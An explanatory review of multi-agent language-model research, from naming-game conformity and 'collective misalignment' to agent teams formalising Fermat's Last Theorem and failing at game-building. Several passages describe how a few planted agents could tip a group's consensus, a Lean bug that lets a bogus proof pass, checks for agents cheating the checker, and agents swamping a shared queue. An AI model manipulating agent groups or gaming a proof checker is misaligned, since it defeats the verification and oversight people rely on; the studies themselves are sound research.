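With fewer committed agents than this, the group stayed in a mixed state. For three of the models, the name groups favoured was also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, overturning a name took a committed majority of 67%.

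In a similar experiment with people, groups that had agreed on a name switched to another once about 25% of members were committed to it. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how the experimenters used ten human groups, with bots making up 15% to 35% of each. Among the language models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a threshold close to 25% for both names. The differences between models are somewhat hard to interpret because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large, had a memory of three games instead of five, and had three runs per test instead of ten.

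### Did the models already know the game?

Research on coordination games is almost certainly in the models' training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply have reproduced what they had read. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled a known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer could say how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also found a line in the program that shortens an agent's list of words after a match, which they say makes later matches on that word trivial.

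In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked assumed the game was against a single opponent. The best strategy against one opponent would be to stick to the first name that matched. In a group, this would block consensus because different pairs match on different names at first. An agent only carrying out a memorised solution would also not give up an established name for one promoted by a committed minority.

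The reply is convincing about which name wins, since the literature on coordination games gives no reason for M to beat Q. It is less convincing about why pairs coordinate at all, because the prompt rewards matching and the models have evidently learned that repeating a successful choice is sensible. The objection about the shortened list is now much weaker, because groups still reached consensus in later simulations that had no such step, only a memory that drops its oldest game.

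### Eleven pairs of words

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran those simulations for *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They kept the rules and the five-game memory but used pairs of words with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young". They tested eleven pairs on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

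Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, so they replaced the model with a table. Each remembered game can have four outcomes, because either player may have said either word. An agent with up to five games in memory can therefore be in

`1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365`

different states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and read off the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its state in the table and picks a word with that probability.

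The study's preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports a check of this shortcut for Phi-4 and the pair "his" and "her". The team compared the table with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. Four states differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance.

With groups of 24 and 1,000 runs for each combination, Flint and colleagues found that a group's preference can depart from its agents' in three ways:

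- Amplification: the agents slightly prefer a word, and the group settles on it more often than a single agent would choose it. This happened with "American" and "Mexican", where "Mexican" won.
- Induction: the agents have no preference, but the group does. With "White" and "African", groups favoured "African".
- Reversal: the group settles on the word its agents initially liked less. With "straight" and "gay", agents preferred "straight" and groups settled on "gay".

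Adding a fixed bias to each agent in the classic naming game produces only amplification. Induction and reversal require agents whose bias depends on what they remember.

The word a group settled on depended on the model as much as on the words available. For a given pair of words, Llama groups settled on the same one in almost every run, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild preferences. When the pair was "her" and "his", individual agents had almost the same preference across all four models, yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". Individual preferences alone would not have been enough to predict this difference.

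Flint and colleagues call these departures "collective misalignment", by which they mean only that the group's choice differs from what its agents would choose alone. The choice need not conflict with human values, and a group that cancelled out its agents' objectionable preference would also count as misaligned.

### Why larger groups become predictable

The table allowed group sizes from two agents to many thousands. In every combination of model and words that reached consensus, the favoured word won more often as the group grew, until it won every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of runs ended on "African" with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

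The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Group size could also reverse the preference. In Llama groups choosing between "straight" and "gay", the reversal appeared only with six or more agents.

In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills every agent's memory, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a large group, lucky and unlucky games roughly cancel out, so the slight bias in how agents respond to their memories has time to determine which word the group adopts.

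Flint and colleagues calculated what happens in an infinitely large group with a mean-field approximation, which replaces an agent's many separate interactions with their average over the group. If `x_k` is the share of agents with memory k, it changes according to

`dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)`

Here `P_k(i, j)` is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after playing an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the second counts agents arriving at it. In a consensus, every agent has the same memory, filled with a single word. The consensus is stable if small departures from it die out.

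According to the preprint's figures, when GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", consensus on either word is stable. A large group that had already agreed on "White" would probably keep it, but one that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on "African". When Llama agents choose between "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, which explains why large groups in the simulations never settled on a word.

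All the agents in a group used the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Real systems often mix models and restrict which agents interact, so their results could be quite different. When agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, induction and the effect of size remained, but reversal needs more testing.

### Agents that see everyone's choice

Agents in the naming game see one partner at a time, but trading programs and users of a shared forum can often see what the whole group is doing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents with this wider view in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), which Science Advances published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

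The group starts evenly split between two meaningless letters. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current letters, and prompts it to choose which letter to support. Agents have no memory, receive no points and get no instruction to agree. The program keeps swapping the two letters, so a model's bias toward one cannot affect the outcome.

After an average of ten turns per agent, groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus had agreed on a name in all 20 runs. Groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in that time.

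To measure the split, let m be the number of agents supporting the first letter minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0 and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first letter closely followed

`P(m) = ½ × [tanh(b × m) + 1]`

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At b = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either side, and at very high b it always joins the larger one. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, where b corresponds to inverse temperature. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes went against a small majority.

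### When a majority sustains itself

Suppose 60% of a large group supports the first letter, so m = 0.2. With b = 0.8, an agent that updates has a 58% chance of choosing that letter. This is less than 60%, so the majority shrinks. With b = 1.5, the chance is 65%, so the majority grows.

The split stops changing when the chance of choosing a letter equals the share of agents that already support it. This gives the mean-field equation

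`m = tanh(b × m)`

The table shows what happens if all the agents update at once in every round. In the experiment, they update one at a time but approach the same final values.

| Round | m with b = 0.8 | m with b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Final value | 0 | 0.86 |

At b = 0.8 the only solution is m = 0, so any majority fades and no consensus forms. At b = 1.5 the equation also has solutions at about 0.86 and −0.86. The even split is still a solution but is no longer stable, so whichever letter gets ahead by chance grows to about 93% support.

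When m is small, tanh(b × m) is almost equal to b × m, so each round multiplies a small majority by about b. The majority therefore grows if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1. Trading volume in the flash-crash example had a similar threshold.

### The largest group that can agree

A group with a 93% majority reaches consensus only when the last few dissenters all happen to choose the majority's letter at the same time. This happens easily in a group of ten but is very unlikely in a group of a thousand. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group agrees quickly only if b is above roughly ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. With b = 1.5, the limit is about 20 agents. A group of 1,000 needs a b of about 3.5.

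For most models, b also fell as the group grew. The critical size is the group size at which the falling b equals the rising requirement. Beyond that size, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

In another experiment, the program split any group that failed to agree into its two camps and let each camp try again. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to agree, and one subgroup of 25 agents did so quickly.

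Poor counting alone does not explain why weak models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly identified the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Prompt wording mattered for some models. Two of five prompts gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, so its limit of 30 may depend as much on the prompt as on the model. The evidence for agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents is thin, since the team timed only one run at that size.

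Larger groups became more predictable in one study and less able to agree in the other, probably because of what each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent sees five past games regardless of group size, whereas in the other study the list in its prompt grows with every agent added.

ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* notes that the strongest models reached agreement in groups larger than the 150 to 300 people often given as the limit for a stable human group. But people hold groups together through relationships, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents only read a list of letters. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the set-up had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo expects that adding goals or rewards would make agreement easier, but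 the study did not test this.

### Majorities that go against the models' preference

Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" or "cats" and "dogs". They used nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and mostly groups of 50. A second number, h, now describes how much the model favours the first opinion, and the equation becomes

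`m = tanh[b × (m + h)]`

A positive h pulls the group towards the first opinion, but a large enough majority for the second can persist if h is small. With b = 1.5, h must be below about 0.14. At h = 0.1, for example, a group can remain at m ≈ −0.75, with most agents supporting the second opinion despite the model's bias towards the first. At h = 0.2, the group always drifts back to the first.

By this calculation, a majority against the model's preference could persist in more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The team then tested 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The equation largely predicted which groups would stay on that side and which would return to the model's preferred one.

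Committed agents can push a group into such a state and then leave. In one test, 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" joined 50 Gemma agents, which otherwise settled on "gender self-identification". The 50 switched and did not switch back after the 35 left. With "renewable energy", even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, committed agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to make it switch.

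The agents in these groups have no memory, so earlier pressure affects them only through the current list of opinions. An attacker may therefore not need many agents. If a few agents post far more than the others, or the software that compiles the list shows them more often, they can look like a majority and tip the group just as a real majority would.

These results also cast doubt on the earlier limits on group size. For the three newer models that De Marzo and colleagues tested with 20 to 500 agents, b stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew. Critical sizes measured on models from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not apply to models from late 2026. Even the newer models in this study are behind the current ones, and the team turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. An agent that reasons before it answers might follow the majority less, or might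 find better arguments for joining it.

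## Large teams of language-model agents on work that divides well

Most practical work requires less agreement than the naming game, in which agents succeed only by making the same choice. Agents can do different parts of the work, as long as the parts fit together and something catches the bad ones. Formal mathematics suits large teams for this reason. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs written as code and accept a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. An agent can therefore use another agent's theorem without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it.

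In 2026, teams of Anthropic's agents twice wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, the first correct one, ran to 129 pages and relied on a large body of earlier mathematics, much of which nobody had yet written in Lean. The agents therefore had to work through thousands of interdependent results, but did not have to discover new ones.

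### A project that no agent could keep track of

Anthropic reports that in several failed early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped fix this, adds that the agents duplicated work. Yet about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof came from these attempts, so the agents could already do some of the mathematics. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble in other long formalisations, where statements drift, dependencies tangle and fixing one part damages another.

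The next attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia group of Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). An agent posts the statement of a theorem, which nobody can edit afterwards. Any agent can then submit a proof, which may use other statements that are still unproved. Suppose theorem T follows from lemmas A and B. One agent posts all three statements, with a proof of T that assumes A and B. Two other agents can then prove A and B separately, without downloading T. Once the platform has accepted both proofs, it marks T as proved. Agents can split A and B in the same way, until the pieces are small enough to prove directly.

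This produces a graph that links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on. An agent that has lost track of the project's state can use the graph to find statements that are ready to work on. Each statement also has a description in plain language, so agents can search for existing results instead of proving them again.

Using the graph, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens. The proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main Lean library. Peng occasionally asked the agents to prioritize a particular theorem, but people wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. People designed the platform and chose the goal, and the outline came from a published account of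 Wiles's argument. The division into thousands of statements emerged as the agents worked.

### One statement on the tenth day

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes how one agent handed another a statement at noon on the tenth day, with an estimate of "weeks". The proof needed the statement for the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, part of Wiles's argument. The second agent had a way to derive it from a more abstract theorem, and wrote a 7,300-line proof of that theorem. The work went quickly because one of the agent's earlier proofs already contained the hard part. The platform accepted the new proof on the first try at 2:16 pm, which automatically made the original statement a theorem. Four minutes later, a third agent's statement that depended on it was proved too.

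The platform accepts a proof only if it compiles and proves exactly the posted statement, with no gaps and no extra axioms. But an agent can waste days trying to prove something false, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 am, corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 pm. On the last day, one reviewer missed a false lemma because it had argued that a certain case held instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

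Agents proved the last open statement at about 10 pm on the eleventh day, and within seconds every statement that depended on it also counted as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But the platform had checked each proof only against the statements it used, so two lemmas could each pass by assuming the other, even though neither had really been proved. A final recheck therefore recompiled the whole collection and looked for circular proofs.

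### A thousand agents with a database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, completed the proof in 28.7 hours. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

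The team did not start from nothing. Anthropic gave it:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that these statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved

The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going. The agents had no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

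Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs at that size had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents shared their work through a database and a code repository. A statement went through these steps:

1. Claim: an agent recorded in the database that it was taking the task.
2. Proof: it wrote the proof on its own branch of the repository, a private copy that no other agent was editing.
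3. Check: it built the proof with Lean's tools and fixed any errors.
4. Merge: it submitted the proof to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked it.
5. Record: it logged the finished work in the database, where the others could see it.

Anthropic supplied the database as a general tool, and the agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and log results. This organisation was emergent in the sense that nobody prescribed it, but the model may have learned it from its training text, since it closely resembles the task lists that human programmers keep.

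The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* credited the platform for the first run's success, on the grounds that nothing else had changed since the failed attempts. The second run suggests that agents need a reliable shared record, but not that particular one. It is weaker evidence that 1,000 agents are better than dozens, because the model was newer and the first team had already worked out which definitions and intermediate results the proof needed. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment".

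Other projects also give no clear reason to prefer very large teams. Chen and colleagues list one textbook of 130,000 lines that 30,000 agents finished in a week, and another of 151,000 lines that six agents on Prove2Me finished in 13 days. The six agents used newer models and the books differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the team.

### Why the agents needed so little conversation

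When several agents edit the same Lean files, a change to one file forces the computer to recompile everything that depends on it, and the agents interfere with each other's work. Earlier projects managed this by sending all changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck. Prove2Me instead keeps the statement of a theorem in one file and its proof in another. An agent can replace a 7,000-line proof without affecting the files that use the theorem, because they depend only on the statement.

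Claims have to be atomic: an agent checks that a task is free and marks it as taken in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could see the same free task and both start on it. The database in the second run supports such steps even when 1,000 agents are writing at once. Claiming tasks this way is simpler than the bidding in a contract net. Bidding is useful when contractors differ, but it matters much less which helper proves a given lemma when they all run the same model.

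The checker removes most of the agents' remaining reasons to communicate, since no agent has to persuade the others that a result is correct or build a reputation for reliability. Agents waiting for a theorem learn that it has been proved when it is marked as such in the shared store, whereas Tambe's helicopter pilots had to inform each other by radio. The graph coordinates the agents much as a half-built nest coordinates termites, except that the checker rejects bad additions.

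The agents in the first run still discussed matters that Lean could not settle, such as whether an unproved statement was true, which route to take and how long the work would take. They estimated time poorly. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, another part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

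### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other machine-written mathematics in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original. Such errors matter less inside the Fermat proof than in a textbook, because an intermediate lemma can have an unintended meaning and the final theorem is still proved if it follows. The statement of the final theorem matters most, and a separate program confirmed that it matches Mathlib's version.

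A fault in the checker could mislead every agent at once. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass as checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, looked for such cheating in the first team's proof. According to The Next Web, Buzzard compiled the code and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which only defined a convenient shortcut. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that the agents exploited a flaw.

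### Ten thousand agents on an unsolved problem

The Fermat teams knew from the start that a proof existed and roughly how it went. OpenAI's agents had no such guide when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

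OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September 2026, covering all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It divided the agents into groups and let them send messages only within their own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. OpenAI avoided having to guess the answer in advance by giving some groups versions A and B, whose proof would show that the motion always stays smooth, and other groups versions C and D, whose proof would show a breakdown.

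The first success came on an easier problem, when nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. This surprised OpenAI's researchers, who then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Groups could therefore follow different approaches for a while before seeing each other's results.

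A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", and that a dispute over credit overshadowed the announcement.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens. Most of the effort therefore probably went into individual work, although a short message can redirect much of it. OpenAI does not explain in its account how the 10,000 agents divided the task or which messages mattered. The researchers designed the groups, the allocation of agents and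 the exchange of ideas between groups, and the agents produced the argument. It is hard to tell whether a smaller group would have found it, because OpenAI reports no such comparison and switched to a further-trained model partway through.

A checker cannot make a problem divide well if nobody knows which pieces would solve it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to resolve P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, the agents had produced 457 lemmas that Lean accepted. Nothing guarantees that these lemmas lead to an answer, so their number is a poor measure of progress. In the Fermat graph, by contrast, each accepted split guaranteed that proving the smaller statements would prove the larger one.

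### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

Most software has no proof of correctness, but tests can catch some of the errors a proof checker would. Early in 2026, Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no leader and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted only one file, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file.

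While hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons, each agent could work on a different one. Later the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that prevented this. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites.

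The team had nearly failed to compile the kernel, because doing so is one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents received different files and so found different bugs, which let them divide the work again.

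Carlini designed the locks and the tests, and assigned some specialist roles, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation. The agents decided what to work on next, usually the most obvious remaining problem. These choices also led them to converge on a single bug. Tests give a weaker guarantee than a proof, and the team did well mainly on what the tests measured. Even with all its optimisations switched on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with none.

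### Forty-five agents with the same prompt

In the compiler project, Carlini chose the specialists. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a team in which some agents became specialists without being assigned to. The team's 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could write on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

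| | Team with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Output tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core code |

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, using about four times as many tokens. However, roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code, and the independent agents had to stay within it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, rather than from cooperation. A fairer comparison would have given the independent agents the same freedom.

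The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Assigned searches cover places that a team might neglect, and using both methods would find more flaws than either alone.

The team's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They had all started with the same model and prompt, so this division of labour came from their different experiences and what they read on the forum. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future, but did not measure how much it contributed in this experiment. The task also tolerated individual failures, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work. When Anthropic asked similar teams to build a computer game, whose parts depend on one another, the results were consistently poor.

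## Teams of language-model agents that do worse than one agent

The Fermat teams benefited from having parts that agents could finish separately and a checker that rejected bad work. Many jobs lack these features. For example, no program can check whether a computer game is fun. On such jobs, a team may do worse than a single agent, or do equally well at a much higher cost.

### Eighty agents build a game

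Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a code repository. Anthropic used three different prompts to organise the swarms. In the first, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, it listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

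The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed that suited human players, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic puts this down partly to the models' poor taste in games. It reports no game by a single agent, so the experiment does not establish that one agent would have done better. But it does reveal how the agents worked together, through two measures:

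- The merge rate is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that reached the main version by the end of the run.
- Code sharing is the proportion of a file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is an average over its files, with more weight on files where it wrote a larger share itself.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another. Its code sharing is

`(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.23`

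An agent that never touches a file anyone else has worked on scores 0.

In swarms of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger swarms had lower merge rates. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but only because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so conflicts were rare. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared a fair amount of code and still merged most of it. Its games were also bad, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of a good product.

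### Why ten copies are worth fewer than ten opinions

The tendency to make the same choice, which helps agents in the naming game, causes trouble in a team that is supposed to divide the work. Copies of one model differ only in what they have read and in the software around them, so they tend to act alike in similar situations. Anthropic saw this in several experiments:

- In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name, `mvp-game-loop`, for their branch of the code.
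- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

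Matching names are harmless, but agents that make matching demands on a shared resource can overload it. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that each requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Any one agent could have got its jobs through sooner by asking more often, but when they all did so, the requests swamped the system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though a forum alone may not be enough, judging by the duplicated compilers.

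Conformity also reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose n agents each estimate a number, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of all the estimates has an error with variance

`σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n`

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The group is therefore worth only

`n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]`

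independent agents.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 agents | Value of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When agents' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging ten agents reduces error less than averaging two independent ones, and adding another 90 makes almost no difference, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between agents. Nobody has measured ρ for Anthropic's swarms, and it would vary with the task. But the formula explains why copies of an agent can vote unanimously for a wrong answer.

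### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents should be more useful to each other when they know different things, provided they share what they know. Psychologists test this in human groups with a task called a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points for A, and each also knows one point for B that the others do not. Each agent therefore knows three points for A and only one for B, but together they know four points for B and three for A.

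Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed job candidates, investments or properties and then voted on which to choose. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. Four agents voting at random would have given the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. If the facts fit into one agent's prompt, dividing them among four can only make the decision harder.

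In these discussions, some agents never mentioned information that only they had, and others mentioned it but gave way once the group seemed to agree. Both failures also occur in human groups.

Other agents' reports can also be false. In a second test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it knew only through reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

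More scepticism would make the agents safer from the lying scout but would hurt them in the hidden-profile test. An agent that ignores any report nobody else confirms would also ignore the decisive facts in that test, because nobody else can confirm them, and would follow the mistaken majority. Trusting lone reports more would help with the hidden profile but make lying easier.

Judging each source separately helps with both. One of Anthropic's benchmarks for the scout test was a policy that trusts each scout until two others contradict it, and then ignores only that scout. This requires repeated dealings and overlapping reports, which a group that meets once to choose a job candidate does not have. Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other.

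### One agent against four kinds of team

The clearest comparison between teams and single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so three agents had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

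| Structure | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and software joins their answers without checking them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work, then checks and combines it | 46.3% | 27.7 |
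| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as one agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns. The results differed greatly between tasks. The next table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
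| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to look at these one at a time and ran out of budget before it had covered enough of them.

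Crafting in Minecraft is a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between agents used up budget that they needed for planning.

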